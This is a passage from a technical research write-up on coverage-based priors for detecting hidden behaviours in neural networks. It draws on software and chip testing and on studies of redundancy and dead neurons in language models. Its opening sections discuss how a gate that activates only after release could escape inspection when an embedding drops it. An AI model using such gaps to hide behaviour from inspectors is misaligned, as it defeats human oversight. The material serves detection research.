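Jermyn's other objection to the multi-gate prior is that it penalises useful redundancy. Programmers often repeat a calculation because it makes a program easier to read or to change later. Copies of a calculation always agree, so a circuit that contains them never reaches the states in which they differ, and the prior lowers its weight for leaving those states unexplored. According to Jermyn, the prior could therefore favour models that are harder to interpret, and it could hurt performance by making models harder for training to modify. One plausible reason for the latter is that when two parts of a model share a calculation, a change that helps one part may harm the other.

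The size of this penalty depends on the size of the groups. The table compares three circuits of 1,000 gates each, with all gates fair and independent except as described below. The first circuit has one gate that never turned on in training, the second has one duplicated pair, and the third consists entirely of duplicated pairs. For *m* = 2, the table shows the penalty added by the duplicates as a multiple of the penalty added by the inactive gate.

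| Gates examined together | One duplicated pair | 500 duplicated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 4.6 |
| 19 | 0.018 | 9.6 |

A single duplicated pair lowers the coverage score much less than an inactive gate does, because it affects only groups that contain both copies. In a thoroughly redundant circuit, however, the duplicates lower the score more than the inactive gate does once the groups have more than three members. Larger groups, which are meant to make hiding harder, also increase the penalty for redundancy relative to the penalty for a hidden gate. Training under this prior could then improve the score more by removing the harmless copies than by removing the one gate an inspector would want to know about.

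Evidence on whether such a penalty harms performance is mixed. In *WLD-Reg*, Laakom, Raitoharju and colleagues (2023) discouraged redundancy by penalising neurons in a network's last hidden layer for having similar outputs. One of the three versions of their penalty adds up the similarity of every pair, much like a multi-gate prior with *k* = 2. For one widely used image classifier, the three versions cut the test error by 0.51 to 0.63 percentage points on a task with ten categories and by 1.25 to 1.44 points on a task with a hundred.

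Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Decorrelating neurons using persistence*, found that penalizing all correlations between neurons gave lower accuracy than penalizing only some of the strongest. They take this as a sign that some redundancy is useful to a network. The comparison is between two kinds of penalty, so it doesn't show that penalizing all correlations is worse than using no penalty. The multi-gate prior is similarly broad, since it covers every group of gates.

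Neither team measured how easy the resulting networks were to interpret, so that part of Jermyn's objection is still a conjecture. Nobody seems to have tested Jermyn's own priors on models with a planted hidden behaviour either.

### Counting coverage in a smaller space

Jermyn's reply to both objections is to stop counting the states of the gates themselves. An *embedding* turns each state of the circuit, a long string of 0s and 1s, into a short list of *d* numbers, which one can picture as a point in a *d*-dimensional space. The next step is to divide that space into small cubes and record the fraction of training samples that land in each one:

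weight ∝ exp(−Σ *p*(cube)ᵐ)

If the embedding has three dimensions and each is cut into ten slices, there are 1,000 cubes to track, regardless of how many gates the circuit has. By comparison, a circuit of 1,000 gates has about 10³⁰¹ listed states. For a fixed number of dimensions, the computation needed for the count grows only polynomially as the slices get finer.

An embedding can also leave out redundant gates. The two comparisons in `is_large` always agree, so one number can represent both, 0 when both are false and 1 when both are true. The new space then needs no room for states in which they differ, so those states don't leave any part of it empty.

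How well this works depends on how the embedding is learned. Jermyn suggests two methods. The first places states close together if few of their gates differ. Duplicates still have some influence under this method, because a calculation that appears five times changes five gates whenever its result changes, so it takes up more of the space than one that appears once. The second places states close together if they come from similar inputs or lead to similar outputs, so the number of copies makes no direct difference.

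Jermyn concedes that an embedding may leave out part of the state space because training never visited it, not because it is redundant. Suppose a circuit has a gate A, a copy of A called B, and a gate R that turns on only after release. In training, their state is always (0, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 0). One number is enough to tell these apart, so an embedding learned from the training data can drop both B and R. After release, the state (1, 1, 1) may then fall in the same cube as (1, 1, 0), which training visited often, and it would not be counted as new.

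Jermyn expected the same difficulty in *fuzzing*, which tests software by automatically running it on huge numbers of generated inputs, but didn't know how people who work on fuzzing deal with it.

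## What have software and chip testers learnt about test goals that no input can meet?

Software testers have dealt with unmeetable test goals for decades. They start from a coverage rule, which turns the text of a program into a list of *test goals*, such as making a certain condition true. The rule takes no account of what the program calculates, so some goals may be *infeasible*, meaning that no input can meet them. *Time to Clean Your Test Objectives* (Marcozzi, Bardin and colleagues, 2018) points out that testers who fail to meet a goal often can't know whether their tests are weak or the goal is infeasible, so they may waste much of their budget on infeasible goals.

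### Infeasible, duplicate and subsumed goals

Marcozzi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that takes the three sides of a triangle. In Python it would be:

```
type = 0
if x == y and y == z:
    type = type + 1
if x == y or y == z or x == z:
    type = type + 1
```

The program ends with `type` at 2 for an equilateral triangle, 1 for an isosceles triangle and 0 for a scalene one, whose sides all differ. We call the program's two decisions "all equal" and "any equal".

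The comparison `x == y` appears in both decisions, and nothing changes `x` or `y` in between. Condition coverage lists "make `x == y` true" once for each decision, but these goals are *duplicates*, because any input that meets one also meets the other. (Marcozzi and colleagues look at the value of every comparison in a decision, even if the program skips some because an earlier one has settled the outcome.) Of the ten goals for the program's five conditions, only six are distinct. The duplicates make the score count the same thing twice, but they don't make any of the ten goals infeasible, because no goal requires one copy of a comparison to be true and the other false.

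Multiple condition coverage does include impossible goals. For the "any equal" decision, it requires all eight combinations of the three comparisons. If two of the equalities hold, so does the third, which rules out the three combinations with exactly two equalities. The other five are reachable, so coverage cannot exceed 62.5%. Any two of the comparisons can take all four of their joint values, so none is a copy of another. As with the XOR trio, the restriction appears only when all three are considered together.

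A goal is *subsumed* by another if every input that meets the other goal meets it too. Decision coverage, which requires each decision to be both true and false, gives an example:

| Goal | Equilateral (2, 2, 2) | Isosceles (2, 3, 2) | Scalene (2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All equal" is true | Met | | |
| "All equal" is false | | Met | Met |
| "Any equal" is true | Met | Met | |
| "Any equal" is false | | | Met |

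Every triangle that makes "all equal" true also makes "any equal" true, and every triangle that makes "any equal" false also makes "all equal" false. A tester who runs only the isosceles triangle meets two goals out of four, for a score of 50%. If we delete the two subsumed goals, the same test meets neither of the remaining two, and the score falls to 0%. (Marcozzi and colleagues use sides of 1, 2 and 1, which would lie flat, but the result is the same.)

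The shorter list better shows how much work is left. A tester who has run only the equilateral triangle also scores 50% on the full list, but needs one more test to finish, while the tester with the isosceles triangle needs two. On the shorter list, the tester with the equilateral triangle scores 50% and the other scores 0%.

The isosceles test can still be useful despite its score of 0%. Suppose the programmer forgot to write `or x == z`. The equilateral and scalene tests would still give the right answers and 100% decision coverage, but the program would misclassify the 2, 3, 2 triangle as scalene. Only the isosceles test would expose the bug. Joint coverage of the two decisions would have required this test, because it is the only one of the three that makes "any equal" true and "all equal" false. Deleting subsumed goals corrects the measurement of progress under a coverage rule, but the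 rule may still be too weak to catch bugs like this one.

### Proving that a goal is infeasible

A tool can check for infeasible goals by turning each one into an *assertion*, a statement that must hold whenever the program reaches a given line. For one of the impossible combinations in the triangle program, the assertion is:

```
assert not (x != y and y == z and x == z)
```

The assertion holds for every input exactly when no input meets the goal, so proving the assertion proves that the goal is infeasible. Marcozzi and colleagues use a method that works backwards from the assertion to a logical formula about the values at the start of the function. A theorem prover then tries to prove the formula. Here the proof is that if `y` and `x` both equal `z`, they equal each other, so `x != y` is false.

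To find subsumed goals, the tool records whether each goal has been met and tries to prove that meeting one implies meeting another. If the implication holds in both directions, the goals are duplicates. The 14 C programs that Marcozzi and colleagues studied have about 222,000 goals, which form more than 10 billion pairs. To reduce the number of proofs, the researchers compare only goals in the same uninterrupted stretch of code. This leaves 3.4 million pairs but misses any duplicates that lie further apart.

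The tool marked 11% of all the goals as infeasible, duplicate or subsumed. The highest share was 27%, for one rule on a small program. On the largest program, the database engine SQLite (about 197,000 lines), the share ranged from 4% to 15% depending on the rule. The table gives totals for three of the four rules. Weak mutation coverage requires tests in which a small change to the code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, would change an intermediate result.

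| Coverage rule | Goals | Proved infeasible | Proved infeasible, duplicate or subsumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition coverage | 27,638 | 0.7% | 5% |
| Multiple condition coverage | 30,156 | 3.2% | 5% |
| Weak mutation coverage | 136,753 | 1.3% | 15% |

The share of infeasible goals is over four times as high for multiple condition coverage, the joint rule, as for condition coverage. In a chess program, the shares were 7.5% and 0.8%. In the earlier calculations for gates, the impossible share also rose when more parts were considered together. Infeasible goals were still a small minority in ordinary code, and most of the goals that the tool marked were duplicates or subsumed. All these figures are minimums, since the tool marks only what it can prove.

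Bardin, one of the tool's developers, had earlier worked with Delahaye and other colleagues to measure how many infeasible goals such proofs miss. *Sound and Quasi-Complete Detection of Infeasible Test Requirements* (2015) reports results for 12 programs of 35 to 319 lines, in which people had already identified 121 infeasible goals by hand. The team's method found 118. The 95% in the paper's summary is an average over combinations of program and rule. On its own, an automatic test generator covered an average of 91.1% of the goals. When the team first identified infeasible goals and left them out of the count, the average was 99.2%.

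They got this result by combining two kinds of analysis, which found 84 and 73 of the infeasible goals when used alone. One works forwards through the program and calculates a range of possible values for each variable. The other works backwards from the assertion, as described above. Their example is a function that checks whether `x + a` is at least `x`. The rest of the program only supplies values from 0 to 20 for `a` and from −1,000 to 1,000 for `x`, so the check always succeeds. The forward analysis calculates these ranges but doesn't take into account that both appearances of `x` refer to the same number. The backward analysis does, but it covers the function in isolation, where `x` could be so large that the sum overflows the space reserved for it. Adding the ranges to the backward analysis completes the proof.

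A failed check in that function is therefore unreachable only for the inputs the rest of the program allows. If a programmer later called the function with a very large `x`, the proof would no longer apply.

No tool can determine, for every goal in every program, whether an input can meet it. Suppose a program runs some arbitrary calculation and then reaches a marked line. An input reaches that line exactly when the calculation finishes, and no general method can decide whether a calculation will ever finish, so the problem is *undecidable*. Tools therefore need a third verdict, "unknown", for goals they can neither meet nor prove infeasible. A system with a finite number of states is an exception, because a tool could in principle check them all. The studies of aircraft software below use such tools, called model checkers.

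Testers can also try to infer redundancy from test results, without proof. Marcozzi and colleagues tried this on seven small programs with thorough tests. They counted a goal as probably redundant if the tests never distinguished it from another goal. This flagged 89% of the goals, many wrongly, whereas proofs confirmed about 14% as infeasible or redundant. The tests had high coverage, but nobody had designed them to separate one goal from another. An inspector who treats two neurons as copies because they matched in every test so far relies on the same kind of evidence.

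### Repeated conditions under the aviation rule

MC/DC, the coverage rule for the most critical aircraft software, is a compromise between single-unit and joint coverage. For a decision with *n* different conditions, *n* + 1 tests are usually enough. In its strict form, the rule requires each condition to have two tests that differ only in that condition and give the decision different outcomes.

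The strict rule can be impossible to satisfy when a decision repeats a condition. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example "(A and B) or (A and C)". The rule counts each appearance of A as a separate condition, so the decision has four. To satisfy the rule for A, a tester would have to change one A while holding the other fixed, but both have the same value on every input. Tests can therefore satisfy the rule for only two of the four conditions, B and C.

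The decision "A and (B or C)" gives the same result on every input but contains A only once. Four tests satisfy the strict rule for all three conditions, so the duplication alone had made full coverage impossible. With the values in the order A, B, C, the tests are (true, true, false), (false, true, false), (true, false, false) and (true, false, true).

A looser form of the rule, *masking MC/DC*, can be satisfied in many such cases. A condition is *masked* when the other values in the decision prevent it from affecting the outcome. Setting C to false masks the A in the second half of the original decision, because "A and C" is then false whatever A is. If B is true, a tester can then change A and attribute any change in the outcome to the A in the first half. Setting B to false and C to true lets the tester check the other A in the same way.

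Chilenski measured how often this matters in code from five aircraft systems. Of the 3,548 decisions with two to six conditions, 58 (1.6%) can't satisfy the strict rule, and only 11 can't satisfy the masking rule, which the current aviation standard, DO-178C, accepts. Repeated and otherwise linked conditions were therefore a minor obstacle in this code, although a certification engineer still has to account for every one.

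### Two versions of one program

A programmer can also change the MC/DC score without changing what the program does. Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage*, compare two ways of writing the same calculation. The *split* version gives the intermediate result a name:

```
e = a or b
out = e and c
```

The *combined* version does everything in one decision:

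```
out = (a or b) and c
```

The table shows two sets of four tests. Its last column gives the correct output if the programmer should have written `a and b` instead of `a or b`.

| Test set | a | b | c | `a or b` | Output | Correct output if `or` is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | False | True | False | False |
| 1 | False | True | False | True | False | False |
| 1 | False | False | True | False | False | False |
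| 1 | True | True | True | True | True | True |
| 2 | True | False | True | True | True | False |
| 2 | False | True | True | True | True | False |
| 2 | False | False | True | False | False | False |
| 2 | True | False | False | True | False | False |

Test set 1 satisfies MC/DC for the split version. Its tests show that `a` and `b` can each change `e`, and that `e` and `c` can each change `out`. But whenever `a` and `b` differ in these tests, `c` is false, which makes the output false. In the combined version, `c` therefore masks `a` and `b`, and the tests satisfy MC/DC only for `c`. They also miss the programmer's mistake, because all four outputs are correct. Test set 2 satisfies MC/DC for both versions and exposes the mistake without using more tests.

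Rajan and colleagues repeated this comparison on six systems from civil aviation. They generated tests that met every achievable MC/DC goal in the split version, removed tests that added no coverage, and ran the rest on the combined version. There, the tests met an average of 70.5% of the achievable goals. They used the masking form of MC/DC, so the strict form's trouble with repeated conditions doesn't explain the drop.

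The next table separates the goals that the tests could have met from those that no test could meet. All percentages are shares of the goals in the combined version.

| System | Met by the tests | Feasible but not met | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager, part 1 | 81.2% | 11.1% | 7.7% |
| Display manager, part 2 | 61.9% | 30.6% | 7.5% |
| Display manager, part 3 | 13.6% | 86.4% | 0% |
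| Flight guidance, prototype | 33.6% | 8.3% | 58.1% |
| Flight guidance, sideways control | 88.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Flight guidance, vertical control | 86.2% | 13.6% | 0.2% |

Two of the systems have very low scores, 13.6% and 33.6%, for different reasons. In part 3 of the display manager, every goal was feasible, but the tests missed most of them. The split version had needed only 23 tests, while the combined version needed 463. In the flight guidance prototype, most of the unmet goals were infeasible. Engineers had translated its logic from tables that repeated many conditions, so large parts of each decision could not affect the outcome. A tester couldn't tell from the scores alone that the display manager needed hundreds more tests while the prototype had little left to test.

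Program structure can therefore raise or lower the coverage score. Naming intermediate values, which programmers often do for clarity, made full coverage easier to reach, while repeating conditions inside a decision made it impossible. Removing the names can create repetition, because a named value can be calculated once and used in several places. If `e` appears in three later decisions, writing it out in full puts three copies of `a or b` into the program.

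The easier score can also hide useless code. In the flight guidance prototype, 91.2% of the goals were achievable in the split version, compared with 41.9% in the combined version. Many conditions could change a named intermediate value but never affect the decisions that used it. Rajan and colleagues regard a low share of achievable goals as a reason to investigate the code, even when the tests meet all of those goals.

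### Whether the harder score finds more bugs

A higher score would matter little if both sets of tests caught the same mistakes. In *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016) tested whether they did on four avionics systems. They made hundreds or thousands of faulty copies of each system, each with one small change, removed the copies whose change could never affect an output, and counted how many of the rest the tests caught. In each pair of numbers below, the split version comes first and the combined version second.

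| System | Number of tests | Faults caught, checking outputs only | Faults caught, checking every variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager, part 1 | 27 / 450 | 1.5% / 67.8% | 72.3% / 68.0% |
| Display manager, part 2 | 69 / 250 | 85.0% / 88.8% | 94.5% / 89.0% |
| Flight guidance, vertical control | 68 / 334 | 51.2% / 85.6% | 92.3% / 85.7% |
| Flight guidance, sideways control | 28 / 63 | 61.0% / 74.9% | 92.3% / 78.1% |

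When testers checked only the outputs, as they usually do in practice, tests for the combined version caught more faults in all four systems. The gap was very large in one system and small in another. The combined versions needed 2 to 17 times as many tests, which may explain some of the improvement.

Checking every variable reversed the result, because the split versions have far more variables to check: 576 in the first system, compared with 28 in the combined version. The reversal suggests that tests for the split version often trigger the fault and produce a wrong intermediate value, but a later step hides it before it reaches an output. Few testers could check all those variables, since they would have to work out the correct value of each one for every test. When Gay and colleagues checked the same variables in both versions, the combined version was ahead again, by 68.0% to 5.3% in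 the first system.

Gay and colleagues recommend measuring MC/DC on the combined version, even if programmers keep the split version for its clarity. Tests for the combined version met at least 99% of the achievable goals in the split version, but tests for the split version met only 13% to 68% of those in the combined version.

The alternative is to change the rule so that splitting a decision doesn't help. Whalen, Gay and colleagues (2013), in *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, require each condition to affect something the tester actually checks, which is usually an output. Let *P*(*t*) be the program's output on test *t*, and let *P*[*c* = true](*t*) be its output on the same test when someone sets condition *c* to true by hand. The rule requires, for every condition *c*:

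- a test *t* for which *P*(*t*) ≠ *P*[*c* = true](*t*)
- a test *t* for which *P*(*t*) ≠ *P*[*c* = false](*t*)

Setting an internal value by hand like this is called an *intervention*. Test set 1 fails the new rule in both versions of the three-input program, because changing `a` doesn't affect the output while `c` is false.

Repeating each test with every possible intervention would be slow, so Whalen and colleagues attach a tag to each condition and track whether the tag reaches an output. This method is approximate. If a program sets its output to 0 when `c` is true and also when `c` is false, the tag reaches the output even though `c` makes no difference to it.

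On versions of the four avionics systems and a microwave oven controller with split decisions, tests that satisfied the new rule caught 91% to 98% of the faults by checking outputs alone, while tests that satisfied ordinary MC/DC caught 3% to 77%. Combining the decisions changed the new rule's results by no more than 3 percentage points, so the way a program is written makes little difference under the new rule.

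The new rule's drawback is that it makes more goals infeasible. In the combined version of part 1 of the display manager, achievable coverage fell from 98.1% under ordinary MC/DC to 68.7% under the new rule. In the split version of the microwave controller, it fell from 98.9% to 68.9%.

Duplicated calculations can create test goals that no input can meet. Suppose a program calculates "p and q" twice, stores the results as A and B, and returns "A or B". When p and q are both true, so are A and B. If someone sets A to false by hand, B keeps the output true, so no test can show that it matters whether A is true. A rule that requires every part to make a visible difference can never be fully met where one part can stand in for another.

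### How aviation engineers deal with code that tests don't reach

Aviation engineers can't close a coverage gap just by writing a test that makes the missing code run. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that the tests have to come from the software's requirements. A test written from the code would tend to treat whatever the code does as correct, and it couldn't reveal that the code does something nobody asked for. The engineers must first find out why the requirements-based tests left the code out, and their response depends on the cause:

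| Cause of the gap | Response |
|---|---|
| The tests are incomplete | Add tests for the existing requirements |
| A requirement is missing | Write the requirement, then test it |
| The code is dead | Remove it and check whether the removal affects anything else |
| The developers deactivated the code | Show that it can't run by accident, or test it in the configuration that uses it |

NASA likewise requires the project manager to act on each cause.

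In this setting, "dead code" is code that can't run in service and isn't needed to meet any requirement. The mismatch check in `is_large` would count as dead if nobody had asked for it. But if the program is required to detect memory faults by making each comparison twice, the check has a purpose, although no ordinary input can trigger it. An engineer could review it by hand, or change `second` during a test to imitate a fault. The coverage report would be the same whether or not the check was required, so the engineer has to look at the requirements to find out. An inspector of a trained neural network can't do this, because nobody wrote a requirement for each neuron.

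According to Whalen and colleagues, developers of critical avionics must demonstrate that any unmet MC/DC goal is impossible to meet. The researchers describe this task as already challenging, and expect their own rule to make it harder.

### Faults that redundancy hides in chips

Chip makers test each manufactured chip for physical defects, and redundancy in the circuit can prevent a test from finding a real fault. They often model a defect as a *stuck-at fault*, in which one line in the circuit always carries 0 or always carries 1. To detect a line stuck at 0, a tester needs an input that would put a 1 on that line in a working chip and would let the difference reach an output. This is the same requirement as in observable MC/DC, except that here the intervention is a physical defect.

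In the example with two copies of "p and q", a fault that leaves gate A stuck at 0 is *undetectable*, because gate B still supplies the right value and the output is correct for every input. If A is stuck at 1, a tester can detect the fault easily, because the output is 1 even when p and q are 0. Gate A can produce both 0 and 1 in a fault-free chip, so single-unit coverage doesn't reveal that the stuck-at-0 fault is undetectable.

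A line can be redundant without having a copy. This circuit has three *and* gates, whose outputs feed an *or* gate:

- G1 = a and b
- G2 = (not a) and c
- G3 = b and c
- output = G1 or G2 or G3

| a | b | c | G1 | G2 | G3 | Output | Output with G3 stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
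| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns are identical, so no input reveals the fault. To detect it, a tester would need G3 to be 1 while G1 and G2 are both 0, which is one of the three joint states that the gates can't reach. G3 is 1 only when b and c are both 1, and then G1 is 1 if a is 1, and G2 is 1 if a is 0.

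G3 may still be there for a good reason. Suppose b and c are both 1 and a switches from 1 to 0. G1 turns off and G2 turns on, but real gates take time to respond, so both may be off for a moment. G3 keeps the output at 1 during that moment, when it could otherwise drop to 0. A chip whose G3 is stuck at 0 would pass every test in the table but could still glitch in use. Likewise, a chip with two copies of a safety circuit could leave the factory with only one of them working. If designers need the redundancy, they can add an input that switches off one copy during testing, so that tests can detect faults in the other.

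Engineers use programs that search for an input that detects each fault. For a circuit without memory, the problem is decidable because the search could in principle try every input. However, all known methods can take impractically long on some large circuits. A search may find a test, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

To keep undetectable faults from lowering the score, engineers commonly report a second percentage alongside the ordinary one:

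fault coverage = detected faults ÷ all listed faults

adjusted coverage = detected faults ÷ (all listed faults − faults proved undetectable)

Each of the four gates above has two possible stuck-at faults at its output, which makes eight faults in all. Tests can detect seven of them, for a fault coverage of 87.5%. Excluding the eighth, which has been proved undetectable, gives an adjusted coverage of 100%. If the search for a test runs out of time, the fault stays in the denominator, because an untried input might detect it.

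## How much redundancy do trained networks contain, and which states does it rule out?

Nobody plans the redundancy in a trained neural network, whereas chip designers add redundant gates on purpose and a programmer can see both copies of a repeated comparison in the code. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors, and researchers find the redundancy afterwards, usually by running a sample of inputs and looking for parts that behave alike or do nothing. They can learn from such a sample that a state is rare, but not that it is impossible.

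### Why training leaves redundant parts

Networks often have more neurons than their task needs. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers at up to four times their standard width. They called a neuron redundant if a weighted sum of other neurons in its layer could explain at least 95% of the variation in its activations on test images. Doubling the width usually more than doubled the number of redundant neurons. They expect that number to grow only in proportion to the width in a network with random weights, so training itself seems to add redundancy. *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which compares neurons' weights instead of their activations, also found more redundancy in wider and deeper networks.

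Training has little reason to remove a harmless copy. Suppose a neuron feeds the output through a weight of 1. Two copies with weights of 0.5 each produce the same output, and so do two copies with weights of 10 and −9, so all three networks make the same errors. (Casper and colleagues use a pair like the last one to show that a neuron can be redundant even though deleting it would wreck the output.)

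Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, doesn't necessarily favour a single neuron over two copies of it. Suppose a ReLU neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, so the squares add up to 2. Two copies whose four weights are all about 0.707 together give the same output, and their squares also add up to 2. This calculation is consistent with experiments by Casper and colleagues, in which weight decay had only a modest effect on redundancy.

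Random starting weights also influence redundancy. When Casper and colleagues changed only the spread of these weights, some networks developed more redundant neurons, and others developed more neurons that could be deleted without changing the answer. Redundancy may arise because several neurons drift towards the same useful feature during training, but this is still a conjecture because they didn't follow individual neurons.

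Dropout, which randomly silences neurons during training, is another plausible cause, since a network that keeps losing neurons should benefit from spare ones. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found backup behaviour in a language model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. In the image classifiers of Casper and colleagues, dropout had only a modest effect. It may even work against exact duplication. Two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights normally receive identical updates and stay identical, but *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) points out that dropout can silence one of them while the other keeps changing.

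Some of the copies that training produces are noisy, and noisy copies need not rule out any joint state. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, studied the last hidden layer of image classifiers. In wide enough layers, the neurons split into groups that carried the same information and differed only by independent noise. These groups formed only when training used regularisation (measures such as weight decay that discourage overfitting) and reached zero error on the training data. Casper and colleagues found redundancy even without regularisation, but they define redundancy more loosely.

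### Neurons that rise and fall together

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted pairs of highly correlated neurons in two language models from 2023, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B. They ran the models on 10,000 yes/no reading questions and included pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8 or at most −0.8. The approach follows *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020).

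Phi-2 had 907,352 such pairs and Llama-2-7B had 21,644, both small fractions of the possible pairs. Singh and Sajjad sampled three layers from each model. A layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons and therefore about 61 million possible pairs, so the count for that model is about 1 in 8,400 of the pairs in the sampled layers.

A correlation of 0.8 is also much weaker than duplication. If two gates are each on for half of the inputs and have that correlation, they disagree on 10% of inputs, so all four of their joint states occur. Singh and Sajjad also tested versions of the models with weights rounded to save memory. Rounding removed 14% to 17% of Phi-2's correlated pairs, whereas exact copies would probably have stayed correlated.

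### Layers that look alike

Whole layers can look far more similar than individual neurons do, partly because each layer in a language model adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, that passes through the whole network. Suppose the total has length 10 and a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, so that everything the layer adds is new. The totals before and after still have a cosine similarity of 0.995, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

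*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) describes an earlier study that found a similarity above 0.99 between adjacent layers. The similarity dropped substantially when the running total was removed. The paper concludes from its own comparison with a baseline that this redundancy comes from the architecture and is not a fault in training.

A single extreme value can also inflate the similarity between layers. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the early layers of LLaDA-8B were nearly identical over spans of 15 layers or more, but excluding one outlier removed much of the similarity. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the early layers were distinct and the later ones more alike, excluding the largest outlier barely changed the result.

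*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) compared layers in 13 language models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters. Among the highly similar pairs, non-adjacent pairs were 3.6 to 15.9 times as common as adjacent ones. But models have many more non-adjacent pairs overall. For example, a 32-layer model has 465 non-adjacent pairs and 31 adjacent ones, a ratio of 15 to 1. The finding therefore shows that similarity extends beyond neighbouring layers, but not that distant layers are more likely to be similar.

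Deleting a layer is a more direct test of whether the model needs it. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) deleted layers one at a time from several models, including the 80-layer Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. The first few layers were critical. In two models with different designs that the paper compares, deleting a later layer did more damage the deeper it was, which suggests that the shallower of these later layers are more redundant.

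*Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) includes a literature review, which reports that many other studies find the most redundancy in the middle and late layers. In work it describes on Llama and Qwen models, the layers that appeared redundant depended on the objective researchers used to identify them. The review also notes that similarity alone doesn't establish that two layers do the same job. Two layers with almost identical running totals still have different neurons, so their similarity doesn't by itself rule out any on/off state.

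### Neurons that never fire

A neuron that never activates lowers even single-unit coverage, unlike a copy of another neuron. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) looked for such inactive neurons in OPT, a family of language models with ReLU neurons, using a large and varied collection of text. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated. The paper suggests that these neurons either can't activate at all or respond to patterns too rare to appear in the collection.

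Singh and Sajjad repeated the search on five models and a smaller OPT model, using five sets of short texts. They counted a ReLU neuron as dead if it output exactly 0 on every input. The other models use smoother activation functions that seldom give exactly 0, so for those they counted a neuron as dead if its activation always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1.

| Model | Dead in first layer | Dead in middle layer | Dead in last layer |
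|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | 21.51% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Singh and Sajjad suspect that the low figures for Llama, Mistral and Qwen come from the activation function those models share, but they didn't test this.

If the silent neurons in OPT-6.7B's first layer can never fire, neuron coverage for that layer can't exceed 77%. About 22% of the layer's two-neuron states would also be impossible, even if the remaining neurons can take every combination of values. In a circuit of 500 duplicated pairs, the figure is 0.05%.

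Some recent models also have many inactive neurons. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) traced one cause to Muon, a popular optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes). Muon adjusts the changes for a whole matrix of weights at once. If a layer has more neurons than inputs, some neurons can get very small changes. They then contribute little to the output, so they also receive little training signal in later steps. To test this explanation, Dewulf and colleagues trained models with a variant of Muon that equalises the size of the changes across neurons, and the inactive neurons disappeared.

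They then examined two published models that other developers had trained with Muon. In Rnj-1, which has 8.3 billion parameters, 5,633 of 524,288 neurons (1.1%) were dead, nearly all of them in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, 2,341 of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer (28.6%) were dead. In both models, more than 99% of these neurons were dead on every collection of text tested, including web pages, code and mathematics, so they probably don't specialize in one of these kinds of text.

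That study, however, uses "dead" in a weaker sense, for a neuron whose typical activation is below 5% of the layer's median and whose training signal is below 1% of the average. Such a neuron may still turn on and off, and a coverage tool would then count both states as reached.

Developers can also make neurons inactive on purpose, because a model with fewer active neurons can run faster. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) added a penalty on activations during training. At the recommended strength, over 30% of the neurons output 0 throughout a training step of about a million tokens. Some of these neurons may still fire occasionally, since a neuron that fires on one token in 10 million has a 90% chance of outputting 0 throughout such a step.

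Smaller samples can be far more misleading. *Sharing Matters* (2024) recorded which neurons were inactive while language models answered factual questions. Fewer than 10% of the inactive neurons were inactive on every example.

### Heads that take over when others fail

Some redundancy appears only when researchers intervene, as with the backup attention heads in GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how much eight known backups compensate when the three main heads that supply the right name are disabled. Disabling the main heads raised the backups' combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, and the model's preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When the researchers also held the backups at their original outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups had made up for at least part of the loss.

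McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation, which they called the Hydra effect, in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as the start of a sentence about which sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output on a different prompt. When the layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the score that the model's preferred answer had lost.

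Some of this self-repair occurs only because a later part of the network had been counteracting the removed part. If an early part adds 1 to a word's score and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the early part also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found individual neurons that work this way, and the GPT-2 heads that lower the correct name's score may do the same.

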